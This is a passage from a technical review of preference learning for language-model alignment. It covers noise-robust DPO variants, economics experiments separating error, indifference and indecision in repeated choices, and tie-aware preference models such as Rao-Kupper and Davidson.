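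The retest is small, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Some people may also have switched to "about the same" instead of reversing their choice. But a single error rate for all pairs and annotators was implausible even before the retest, and several training methods don't assume one.

### Predicting the flip rate from the pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* proposes flipping-aware DPO, which treats labelling as two stages. The annotator first forms a preference, which favours the recorded winner with Bradley-Terry probability p. Then something external, such as a distraction, reverses the label with a probability ε that depends on the pair. The loss is the exact loss for random flips, −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)], except that each pair has its own ε.

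Its gradient weight is plain DPO's weight, 1 − p, multiplied by (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε]. The table shows how strongly a label pushes the model towards the recorded winner.

| Flip probability of the pair | Model gives the recorded winner 88% | Model gives the recorded winner 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.23 | −0.09 |

A modest flip probability reduces the effect of a surprising label by about three quarters. At a flip probability of 0.5 the label has no effect, and above 0.5 it counts as evidence for the response the annotator did not choose.

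A logistic regression predicts ε from the responses' length, log-probability under the language model, and implicit DPO reward. The reasoning is that annotators make more mistakes when responses are long, hard to read or close in quality. For each property, the regression uses the average of the two responses' values and the absolute difference between them, so swapping the responses doesn't change ε. It can therefore represent annotators who make more mistakes on long responses, but not annotators who mistakenly favour the longer one.

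Training starts with plain DPO, so that the language model has learned something about preferences before it helps to estimate errors. Next, a warm-up fits the flip regression, and then training alternates between the two. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

The paper proves that the method learns the right preferences if the flip probabilities are correct. It also proves that the flip regression converges to the right values if the preference model is correct. Neither theorem shows that the method can learn both the preferences and the flip probabilities from the labels alone.

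To test the method, the researchers removed pairs with nearly equal scores from UltraFeedback, then flipped some of the remaining labels. They built a random logistic model of the same kind, adjusted it to select the intended share of pairs, and flipped every label whose flip probability under that model was at least 0.8. The regression could use only the length features in these runs. The next table gives the share of unaltered test pairs that a one-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked correctly.

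| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Smoothing | Correction | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Flipping-aware DPO did about as well with 40% of labels flipped as with 20%. This makes sense when a rule decides the flips, because a method that learns the rule can undo them. A tired annotator's mistakes probably follow no such rule. The results with 0% of labels flipped are more relevant to real labels, and the method ranked the test pairs best there too. However, this did not lead to better writing: its responses beat the starting model's 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for plain DPO.

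### Estimating each annotator's reliability

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the error rate vary with the annotator. Each annotator has a reliability η, the probability that their label matches the true preference. The method repeats three steps.

It begins by calculating the probability w that each label is correct, given the model's current p and the annotator's current η:

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

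The log-odds of w are the margin plus log[η/(1 − η)], so a reliability of η = 0.9 adds 2.2 to the margin. If the model gives the recorded winner a 50% chance (a margin of 0), w is 0.9. If it gives the recorded winner a 12% chance (a margin of −2), w falls to 0.55, and at a margin of −4 it is 0.14.

The language model then trains on soft labels of w for the recorded winner and 1 − w for the other response. Finally, each annotator's η becomes the average w of their labels. In practice, RE-PO starts every η at 0.9 and updates it as a running average after each batch.

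A label pushes the model towards the recorded winner with strength w − p, which equals the gradient of the flipping-aware loss with ε = 1 − η. The two methods share a noise model and differ in whether ε varies by pair or by annotator. When η is above one half, even a surprising label pushes the model towards the recorded winner, though weakly. If η falls below one half, every label from that annotator pushes the model towards the response they rejected.

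Cao's team trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback data and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses. RE-PO raised DPO's score from 28.5% to 35.5%, while smoothing reached 29.7% and the robust DPO correction 28.1%. With Llama-3-8B, RE-PO raised DPO's score from 40.8% to 44.1%. The team also added RE-PO to three other training losses, and it beat smoothing in six of the eight combinations of loss and model.

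The UltraFeedback data don't identify annotators, so these runs treated all labels as coming from one annotator. The seven-point gain therefore cannot come from distinguishing careful annotators from careless ones. The gain also depended on setting the starting reliability to 0.9, since the score was about 31% with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, RE-PO improved DPO by 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama.

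RE-PO measures an annotator's reliability by their agreement with the model, which has learned mostly from other people. Suppose ten annotators label many pairs like the one about leaving a secure job to train as a nurse. Nine always pick the encouraging response and one always picks the cautious one. Plain training would learn a 90% preference for encouragement. RE-PO's best fit is a 100% preference, which treats the tenth annotator as wrong every time and counts that person's labels as further support for encouragement. Yet the tenth annotator's choices never change, so their retest agreement is 100%, which means no errors under the flip model.

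Something similar may happen on MultiPref. Most annotators ended with high reliability scores, but a minority ended with much lower ones because their labels kept conflicting with what the model was learning. Cao and colleagues call these annotators noisy, but both careless people and careful people with unusual tastes would get low scores.

RE-PO's convergence theorem assumes a model that already matches the true preferences perfectly. In a test with artificial noise, RE-PO's estimates closely followed the real reliabilities, but the test treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added errors at random. The paper acknowledges that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method trust the wrong labels.

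### Discounting surprising labels without a flip rate

Dr. DPO, proposed by Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, doesn't estimate error rates. It changes how the loss combines the pairs:

loss = −β′ log[average of p^(1/β′)]

Here p is again the probability that the model gives the recorded winner, and β′ is a setting with a default of 1. Plain DPO maximizes the average logarithm of p, which a single very surprising label can lower a lot. At the default setting, Dr. DPO maximizes the average of p itself, which no single label can lower much. Each label's weight in the training update is then proportional to p(1 − p), so a label the model gives 12% has the same weight as one it gives 88%. Under plain DPO, the 12% label has about seven times the weight.

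Smaller values of β′ more sharply reduce the weight of labels that the model gives a low probability. In the paper's example, the model gives one label a probability of 0.90 and another 0.37. With β′ at 0.1, the second label's weight is practically zero, though a choice with a 37% probability is not unusual. The formula gives the most weight to pairs whose recorded labels the model gives the highest probability, although Wu's team describes the method as preparing for the worst case.

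Dr. DPO still requires a decision about how much of the inconsistency is error. Suppose 80% of many repeated labels favour A. The average probability of the recorded labels is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), where p now stands for the model's probability of A. This average rises until p reaches 1, so the default setting, which maximises it, turns an 80% preference into certainty, as the robust DPO correction does at ε = 0.2. With β′ = 2 the fitted probability is 0.94, and it approaches 0.80 only as β′ becomes very large.

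Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. With no added flips, its accuracy was 66.22%, against 63.63% for plain DPO. With 40% of labels flipped at random, the accuracies were 58.83% and 55.23%, so most of the lead was already there without added flips. The researchers take this as a sign that the original labels contain errors, which is possible, but a loss that limits the effect of outliers could also help for other reasons. The win rates are harder to explain by label errors, because responses from Dr. DPO beat the dataset's preferred responses more often with 40% of labels flipped (61.65%) than with no added flips (56.67%).

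*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines a similar loss with filtering. It adds a term equal to 1 − p to the DPO loss and gives that term 14 times the weight of the DPO loss. After each round of training, it drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and builds replacement pairs from the model's own responses. On a summarization dataset, Llama-2-7B trained this way beat the reference summaries about 79% of the time, whether or not 40% of the labels were randomly flipped. With plain DPO, the win rate fell from 56.8% without the flips to 35.2% with them.

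Minimizing the average of 1 − p is the same as maximizing the average of p, so the added term has the same optimum as Dr. DPO at its default. Liang's team proves that the optimal probability is 1 for any response preferred more than 50% of the time. They present this as noise tolerance, because randomly flipping fewer than 50% of the labels doesn't change the optimum. But it also means that a response people prefer 60% of the time is treated the same as one everybody prefers. The team keeps a small share of the ordinary DPO loss partly because its softer probabilities might prevent discrimination against minorities.

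### Why a richer noise model does not settle the matter

The strongest argument for these methods is that a flexible enough noise model can account for any inconsistency. If a single error rate ε is too crude, it can vary with the length of the responses, the difficulty of the question, the annotator and the time of day. Ties would then count as pairs with a high flip rate, and changing moods as another source of error.

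Such a model could fit the labels, but in too many ways. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a general version with two error rates per pair, one for each direction. Suppose again that 80% of repeated labels favour A. All four rows below predict exactly that share.

| True preference for A | True A recorded as B | True B recorded as A | Labels for A |
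|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 20% | 0% | 75% | 80% |

The preference that the reward model should learn could be a certain preference for A, a real 80–20 split, a tie, or a preference for B hidden by a strong bias. More labels for this pair won't show which it is, because they only measure the 80% more precisely. Luo and colleagues use a method that gives every pair a separate reliability weight. They acknowledge that such a model is saturated, meaning that it has enough free parameters to fit anything, and they rely on the assumption that most labels are correct.

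Every method of this kind needs an assumption from outside the labels. Flipping-aware DPO assumes a particular, simple relationship between the error rate and features such as length. RE-PO assumes that annotators share one true preference. These assumptions are reasonable for factual questions, but harder to defend when people are choosing between encouragement and caution. Response length affects which response people prefer as well as how often they make mistakes. If annotators really disagree about long answers, a flip regression may estimate a high error rate for them.

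### Surprising labels that are correct

All four methods use the model's own prediction to decide which labels to doubt. Some surprising labels are plainly wrong. In one RE-PO example, the prompt asked only for a category number. The recorded winner gave the right number and then rambled through unrelated problems, while the loser gave the same number with a short explanation. RE-PO estimated about a 4% chance that this label was correct.

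But even a perfect preference model could not identify most errors this way. Luo's team calculated the lowest possible error rate for telling a correct label from a reversed one when the true margin is known and both are equally likely beforehand. It is 1/(1 + exp(|margin|)), which is 5% at a margin of 3, 20% for an 80–20 preference and 50% for a tie. Their theorem guarantees that one label per pair can reveal every flip only if all margins exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of pairs. For the 19,852 pairs in their language-model experiment, that threshold is 9.9, or a preference of 99.995%.

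In that experiment, the team's method, RW-DPO, flagged 30% to 31% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones. At most half of the flagged labels were flips. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a similar result for a method that gives less weight to pairs whose margin shrinks sharply when the model changes slightly. The method was tested with 20% of labels flipped. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30.1% had flipped labels and about 70% had unaltered ones.

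A method can improve the language model without finding the errors. Luo and colleagues compared RW-DPO with PLC-DPO, which mixes each label with its reverse according to the model's margin. When 20% of labels were flipped, those labels received 20% of PLC-DPO's correction, the share expected from choosing pairs at random. Yet both methods had an average win rate of about 54% against DPO trained on clean labels. RW-DPO also scored 52.8% when no labels had been flipped. A better win rate is therefore weak evidence that the labels a method treated as unreliable were wrong.

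Down-weighting a correct but unusual label can make later labels like it seem less plausible. If people prefer A 80% of the time, one label in five favours B for good reason. Once training down-weights those labels, the margin for A grows, and later labels for B become more surprising. Luo's team describes how margins grow after each round of down-weighting, so a fixed threshold flags more and more pairs. RW-DPO limits the problem by measuring each margin relative to the spread of all margins. This keeps the number of flagged pairs under control, but labels that disagree with the majority are still the most likely to be flagged.

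### What injected flips leave out

Most of these experiments reverse some of a dataset's labels at random and treat the original labels as the truth. Random flips don't depend on the content of the responses, so the remaining labels still reflect a consistent preference, which the model can learn and use to discount the flipped ones, as the methods assume. The experiments provide little evidence about ties or constructed preferences, because they treat the original labels for those pairs as correct.

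Dr. DPO and RW-DPO can do little better than plain DPO, or even worse, when label errors follow a pattern. Cho and colleagues also flipped labels according to response length, so that the data wrongly favoured shorter responses. Once the flips reached 20% of labels, Dr. DPO ranked test pairs less accurately than plain DPO. A model that has learned the false preference for short responses assigns low probability to the correct labels, so a method that gives less weight to improbable labels preserves the mistake. In simulations by Luo and colleagues where flips depended on an irrelevant feature, RW-DPO's error in direction was 0.566, barely better than plain DPO's 0.591.

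None of these experiments asked the same annotator twice. A developer could send the most suspect labels back to the people who gave them, mixed with ordinary pairs. An annotator who slips 20% of the time would give the same label again on only 20% of the pairs where the first label was a slip, but on 80% of those where it reflected a firm, unusual preference. Retesting would stop a method from reversing the labels of someone like the tenth annotator, who consistently holds a minority view. It would not distinguish that person from someone with a lasting misconception, or a slip from a constructed preference.

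## Economics experiments that separate error, indifference and indecision

Economists knew about changed answers long before reward models existed. They usually study choices between gambles for small sums of real money, so that careless answers cost participants money. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) listed several ways to treat a person who picks a over b and soon afterwards b over a. One can call the change an error, deny that the two questions were the same, or treat every inconsistency as indifference. They warned that the last option would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". No set of repeated answers could count against that explanation, because it fits any changed answer.

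Davidson and Marschak preferred to build a utility scale from choice probabilities, on which a larger difference in utility means a more one-sided choice. Bradley-Terry rewards form a scale of this kind. They also saw that such scales fail when people always choose the same option. People always take six cents over five and $5,000 over nothing, so the scale absurdly makes the two differences in utility equal. A reward model would have the same problem with two responses that differ only by one spelling mistake, because the correct version might win every time even though it is barely better.

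### Asking the same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 students ten choices between lotteries that paid between 5 and 200 tokens, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. In three choices, one lottery was better in every way, such as 103 tokens for certain against 98 for certain. Three others had a clearly better option, such as 85 tokens for certain against equal chances of 12, 14, 16 and 96. The remaining four were hard, such as an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens against equal chances of 32, 45, 45 and 56.

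The students first answered each question three times, with other questions in between and no warning that any would be repeated. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, after being told that they would. In the first part, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, compared with 71% in the second. The table gives the range across questions of each type.

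| Type of question | Students who changed, repeats far apart | Students who changed, repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One option better in every way | 0–6% | 0% |
| One option clearly better | 0–3% | 1–6% |
| No clearly better option | 39–51% | 33–48% |

On the hard gambles, 48% of people changed at least one of their three answers, so two answers from the same person matched 68% of the time on average. They were therefore about as unstable as the chatbot comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

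A single flip rate cannot produce this table. At ε = 0.2, 48% of students would have changed an answer on each question, including the choice between 103 tokens and 98. The repeats in a row are also evidence against subtler kinds of error, because a student who chose a lottery a few seconds ago can choose it again and has little time for a change of mood. On hard questions, students took a median of 7 seconds over the first answer and 2 seconds over each repeat, which is about as long as it takes to move the mouse, so they don't seem to have been reevaluating the lotteries. If errors or shifting tastes were the cause, we would expect students to change answers when the repeats were far apart but never when they were in a row. Only 18 of the 80 students fit this pattern, and another 49 changed answers in both parts.

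Most students who changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row later said they had done so deliberately. Two coders classified the students' explanations and agreed on 52 of them. Of those 52 students, 41 gave a deliberate reason, usually hedging or diversification, six said they had changed their minds, one said they were indifferent, and none reported a mistake.

Economists call this deliberate randomization, meaning that the person prefers a mixture of the options to either one alone. Each student was paid for one randomly drawn round, so answering A, A, B amounted to choosing A with a two-thirds chance. One theory is that mixtures appeal to people because they are unsure of their own tastes. For example, a person might value A at $6 and B at $2 under one set of tastes, and the reverse under another. If the person judges each option by its worst case, either one alone is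 worth $2, while a coin toss between them is worth about $4 under both sets of tastes.

Indifference doesn't explain the mixing well, because 29% of the students gave up a token at least once to have the computer toss a coin, mostly on hard questions. Someone who finds A and B equally good gains nothing from a coin toss and has no reason to pay for one. A later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), suggests that some people randomize because they cannot compare the options. It also accepts that mistakes and changing preferences cause some of the inconsistency.

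Annotators have less reason to hedge than subjects in these experiments, because what they receive doesn't depend on a randomly drawn label and they usually don't know that a pair will be repeated. But announcing the repeats in a retest could encourage some annotators to vary their answers on purpose.

### The case for noisy evaluation

The main rival explanation is that people evaluate options with random error, and choose wrongly more often when the values are close. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) defend it in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, partly by pointing to a design flaw in the earlier experiment. The options' expected values differed by 15 to 60 tokens in the clearly-better questions and by at most 7.25 in the hard ones, with nothing in between. The hard questions may therefore have been hard only because the options were close in value.

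To fill this gap, their own first experiment gave 103 students 37 pairs of lotteries, repeating each pair four times but never in a row. It used 20 further pairs to estimate each student's attitude to risk. On average, students were inconsistent on 50% of the hard pairs, 1% of the pairs in which one lottery was clearly better, and 16% of the 30 new pairs, most of which were between these two groups in difficulty. The estimated difference in value between the two lotteries in a pair predicted how consistently students chose.

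The same students then chose an explicit mixture for each pair by picking an urn of four balls, with zero to four for one lottery and the rest for the other. If the students had been trying to carry out such mixtures in their repeated choices, each lottery's share of the choices should have matched its share of the balls. The shares matched in only 15% of the 945 cases where a student asked for a mixture, while tossing a suitably weighted coin for each choice would have produced a match in about 41%. In 61% of these cases the student had chosen the same lottery all four times, compared with about 25% expected from the weighted coin.

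Paid coin tosses were also rarer than before. In another experiment, 221 people chose a coin toss 12% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when they had to pay for it, and 165 never paid for one. Alós-Ferrer's team accept that some people like to randomize when the option is openly offered. They add that warning people about repeats may suggest that varied answers are wanted. Their evidence is strongest for repeats that are far apart, which is also how annotators normally see them.

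Noisy evaluation does not easily explain why people choose consistently when one option is better in every way. Only 4 of the 103 students were inconsistent when choosing between the lotteries paying 103 and 98 tokens, even though these were closer in expected value than most of the hard pairs. The same pattern appears in Davidson and Marschak's choice between six cents and five. Consistency depends on how easily people can compare two options as well as on how far apart the options are in value.

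Neither side's data support using one flip rate for all pairs. If the noisy-evaluation account is right, a response chosen 80% of the time has a share that mostly reflects how much better it is than the alternative, so the robust DPO correction would exaggerate the margin between them.

### Improving one option slightly

Answers change most on hard pairs, but that doesn't show whether the options are equal or people cannot compare them. The small-improvement test can distinguish the two cases, because if two options are equal, a better version of either must beat the other.

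In the nursing example, A is the encouraging response and B is the one about lost income. A+ is A with accurate details of a grant for nursing students added. An annotator picks A+ over A 95% of the time and picks A over B half the time. The informative comparison is between A+ and B.

| Comparison | If A and B are equal | If the annotator cannot compare them (example) | Bradley-Terry fit to the example |
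|---|---|---|---|
| A+ chosen over A | 95% | 95% | 81% |
| A chosen over B | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| A+ chosen over B | 95% | 55% | 69% |

Bradley-Terry scores fit the case of equality exactly: A and B get the same score, and A+ scores 2.94 points higher than both. No set of scores fits the undecided annotator. With equal numbers of labels for the three comparisons, the best-fitting scores give B a 64% chance of beating A, although the annotator chose them equally often. A scores lower than B because the annotator strongly favored A+ over A but chose B almost as often as A+.

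People sometimes behave like the undecided annotator. Agranov and Ortoleva's overview describes an experiment in which people chose between a guaranteed sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing, and could mix the two. On average, they wanted a mixture for every guaranteed sum between $5.30 and $12. Someone who likes more money can be exactly indifferent at only one sum, so an extra dollar should have settled most of these choices.

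The test rests on assumptions about how people choose. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) derives the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incomplete preferences. For example, an annotator who rates every response on one scale but notices only differences of more than 1 point can look undecided. Suppose A is worth 0, B is worth 0.6, and improving A to A+ adds 1.2. The annotator notices that A+ is better than A, but not that it is better than B, because that difference is only 0.6.

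Improving B instead by the same amount reveals this, because B is then worth 1.8 and the annotator easily sees that it beats A. If an annotator uses a single scale and can notice the improvement, at least one of the two improved responses must clearly beat the other response's original version. If neither does, the annotator probably cannot compare the originals.

Ok and Tserenjigmid use a more general definition, in which two options are equal only if a person treats them identically when comparing them with every third option. Their conditions also cover choices from larger sets, which suggests a shorter version of the test where the annotator sees A, B and an improved B together. An annotator who considers A and B equal should always pick the improved B. An undecided annotator will sometimes pick A and sometimes the improved B, but never the original B, because the improved B is plainly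 better.

Ok and Tserenjigmid's condition for indifference is so easy to satisfy that, if annotators occasionally pick each response by accident, they would count as indifferent in every comparison, as Davidson and Marschak feared. A developer would therefore have to allow for some slips, for instance by treating a response that wins 95% of the time as one that always wins.

### Letting people choose both options, or neither

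Experimenters can also stop forcing people to name one winner. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people select as many options as they liked from each of 50 sets of two, three or four. The options were six bundles of gift cards, each worth £20. The computer then drew one of the sets for payment. Anyone who had selected everything in that set received a random bundle from it. Everyone else chose one bundle from the set, and lost some cash if they chose one they had not selected earlier. People with a clear favourite therefore had a reason to leave something out, while indifferent people lost nothing by selecting everything.

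Participants selected both bundles in 16% of the two-option sets. The choices of 100 participants roughly fit a consistent ranking that allowed ties, and 83% of those rankings contained at least one tie. Selecting both bundles could mean that a person was indifferent between them or could not compare them, since an undecided person may be just as happy to leave the choice to chance.

Charging people to postpone a decision can help separate indifference from indecision, because an indifferent person can take either option at once and has no reason to pay. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people 15 sets of lotteries five times each and let them avoid or defer any choice at a small expected cost. People seldom did so, and mainly when no lottery was better in every way or the lotteries were complicated.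 About a quarter of the participants made all 75 decisions in line with one stable ranking, and about half of those rankings included at least one tie.

Some of the inconsistency also disappeared with practice. The share of people whose choices fitted a strict ranking nearly doubled between the first and last rounds, to 57.5%, though they received no feedback. Labels from an annotator's first session may therefore contain more error than labels from later sessions.

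### Questions to add to a set of repeated labels

Labelers would use an "about the same" button for many ties, but also for some pairs they are undecided about. Some reward models can learn directly from these answers. Two follow-up questions would identify ties better, one comparing an improved A with B and the other comparing an improved B with A. The table shows the expected results if the improvements are easy to notice but too small to overturn a firm preference.

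| Annotator | Both improved responses win | Neither wins | A wins both times, or B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds A and B equal, 5% slips | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Cannot compare them, picks at random | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Firmly prefers one, 20% slips | 16% | 16% | 68% |

Ties are easy to identify after a few dozen pairs. Indecision and slips are harder to tell apart, and a real dataset would mix all three kinds of pair. The questions also don't distinguish slips from constructed preferences, because the annotator in the consideration model would also produce the bottom row unless the added detail changed what came to mind.

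A separate "I can't compare these" button would help identify indecision. Charging for it would be less useful than in the laboratory, because annotators don't receive the response they choose, and even a small charge might stop undecided people from pressing it. The button's wording also matters. Agranov and Ortoleva's overview contrasts two studies that offered the same kind of random draw. In one, 53% of people handed their decision to a free coin toss. In the other, the option was worded "I am not sure what to choose", and people picked it less than 10% of the time.

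Undecided annotators may not choose at random when forced. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) gives an invented example in which X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone must choose. When people may declare themselves undecided, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people are undecided, so six of those seven must have backed X when forced. In a small pilot survey, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that discarding undecided votes leaves the balance between the options unchanged (p < 0.01). If a developer adds an "undecided" button and drops the pairs on which annotators press it, the remaining labels will therefore probably favour somewhat different responses than forced choices would.

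## Preference models that let annotators answer "about the same"

Developers who offer annotators a tie button usually discard the ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the developers of Llama 3 removed pairs of similar responses before training with DPO. This can lose a lot of data. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that 29.4% of the comparisons were ties in a dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models. To keep the ties, a developer needs a preference model with three possible outcomes.

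### Two explanations of a tie

The statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed one in 1967. They assumed that judges perceive the difference between two options imperfectly and cannot detect a difference smaller than some threshold α. If the perceived difference is below the threshold, the judge declares a tie. With m as the reward margin of A over B, and ν = exp(α), the probabilities are

P(A wins) = σ(m − α)

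P(B wins) = σ(−m − α)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) σ(m − α) σ(−m − α)

Roger Davidson, a different Davidson from the co-author of the 1958 paper on choice, started in 1970 from a rule about odds. Allowing ties should leave the odds of A winning against B winning at exp(m), as in Bradley-Terry. He added that the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, which gives

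P(A wins) = 1 / [1 + exp(−m) + 2ν exp(−m/2)]

P(tie) = 2ν exp(−m/2) × P(A wins)

Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 in the Rao-Kupper model and to 1 in Davidson's, so that equally good responses tie half the time in both. At a margin of 2, exp(m) is 7.39. Under Rao-Kupper, the better response wins with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 3), or 71%, and loses with probability 1/(1 + 3 × 7.39), or 4%. The remaining 25% are ties.

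| Margin of A over B | Bradley-Terry: A / B | Rao-Kupper: A / tie / B | Davidson: A / tie / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 2 | 88% / 12% | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 4 | 98% / 2% | 95% / 5% / 1% | 78% / 21% / 1% |

At ν = 1, P(A wins) in Davidson's model reduces to σ(m/2)². An annotator would produce the model's probabilities by judging the pair twice, independently, with half the margin each time, and declaring a tie whenever the two judgments disagreed.

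Whether dropping ties is safe depends on the model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's as a gated model, in which the annotator either names a winner or calls a tie, and the choice of winner follows Bradley-Terry. A reward model trained without the ties therefore still learns the right margin. Under Rao-Kupper, 94% of the decisive answers favour A when the true margin is 2, so Bradley-Terry training on those answers alone would learn a margin of 2.8.

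### From probabilities to training losses

The loss for a label is minus the logarithm of its probability, as before. Putting the DPO margin in place of m gives the two methods that Chen and colleagues call DPO-RK and DPO-D. A reward model can use the same formulas with its own scores. For a win, the Rao-Kupper loss is −log σ(m − α), which is the DPO loss with the margin reduced by α. For a tie it is

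−log σ(m − α) − log σ(−m − α) − log(ν² − 1)

The Rao-Kupper loss for a tie is lowest when the two responses have equal rewards. Apart from a constant, it is the loss for a win by A plus the loss for a win by B, so a tie has the same effect on training as one full win for each side. A Davidson tie has the effect of half a win for each side. At a margin of 2, a tie label therefore pulls the rewards together with a weight of 0.67 under Rao-Kupper and 0.23 under Davidson.

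Plain Bradley-Terry can also use ties if the developer counts each as half a win and half a loss. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, say this can work well for estimating competitors' strengths, though it doesn't give the probability of a tie.

### What a forced choice does to an indifferent annotator

Without a tie button, an annotator who finds two responses equally good has to pick one at random. With enough labels, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss handles this correctly. A hundred random picks usually split within about five percentage points of 50–50, which corresponds to a reward margin within 0.2 of zero.

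Fitting single labels closely causes the harm, because the loss keeps falling as the margin widens whenever a pair's labels all agree, and a single label has nothing to disagree with. If annotators choose at random, two labels still agree half the time, and five agree about 6% of the time.

Automatic labels can also turn ties into preferences. In an UltraFeedback example from Guo and colleagues, GPT-4 scored two answers about the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois at 8.5 each, but a popular version of the dataset lists one as the winner. Such ties make up 12.1% of that version.

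Forced choices also affect responses that are close but unequal. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model and toss a coin whenever they would have declared a tie. With unlimited labels, Bradley-Terry then learns the margin

m + log{[2ν + (1 + ν²) exp(−m)] / [1 + ν² + 2ν exp(−m)]}

The margin is zero for equal responses, which is correct, but other margins shrink. At ν = 3, a margin of 2 becomes 1.61, and no margin shrinks by more than 0.51.

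Liu and colleagues also tried to undo the shrinkage in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, which has no ties. When they assumed ν = 5, the accuracy of a very small DPO model rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. But shrinkage doesn't change which response scores higher, so the gain probably has another cause, such as a change in how strongly each label affects training.

The assumption that annotators toss a coin when forced to break a tie is also doubtful. In the Rao-Kupper model, people who declare a tie may still perceive a faint difference. If they follow it when forced to choose, A wins with probability σ(m), as in Bradley-Terry, and the margin does not shrink.

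The pilot survey in *Indecision Modeling* allows a rough test of this. It asked 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", and gave 581 votes to the more popular patients, 74 to the less popular ones and 275 to the coin. Splitting the coin votes evenly gives the more popular patients 77% of the total. A separate group of 60 people, who had to choose, gave them 83%. A Rao-Kupper model fitted to the first group's pooled totals predicts 81% under a forced choice if people follow their faint leanings. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin votes would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice, so the coin option concealed a preference.

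### Adding ties to DPO

Chen and colleagues tested both tie models on translation and summarization. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a seven-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They paired the best translation with the worst as a clear preference and the two with the closest scores as a tie, so half of the training pairs were ties.

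The summarization experiment used human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. These had no tie labels, so the researchers trained a DPO model on all the pairs and labeled the pair with the smallest margin for each post a tie, which made about 15% of the pairs ties. A separate reward model then compared the trained models' summaries with 256 human-written ones.

Each method was run with several values of β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows each method's best score and how far that model had moved, measured by KL divergence. It leaves out one DPO run whose translations were three times as long as the reference translations.

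| Training | Chinese–English BLEURT | Distance moved | Summary win rate | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

Training ordinary DPO on tied pairs as well as clear ones, with one response in each tie labelled the winner, lowered the best score on both tasks. Modelling the tied pairs as ties restored the translation score and kept the model much closer to its starting point. On summaries, DPO-RK did not match the best DPO run, but it did better than DPO when the models stayed close to their starting point. At a distance of about 10 from that point, DPO trained on clear pairs had a win rate of 63.7%, and DPO-D had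 a win rate of 67.2%. With only 256 summaries, this gap could be due to chance.

The French–English translation results show a weakness in the evaluation. The best BLEURT scores of all four methods were within 0.2 points of each other, but DPO-RK's best run produced translations 20% longer than the references. That run scored 31.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, while a DPO run with nearly the same BLEURT score reached 38.9. BLEURT penalizes long translations little, and modelling ties did not prevent the model from exploiting this.

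The clearest benefit was in the margins on new translation pairs. With β at 0.1, DPO trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs an average margin of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. It predicted with near certainty, in either direction, that one of two equally good translations was better. Including the ties in ordinary DPO reduced the standard deviation to 4.8, and DPO-RK reduced it to 1.3. Even with forced labels, then, training on tied pairs helped DPO give equally good translations more similar scores.

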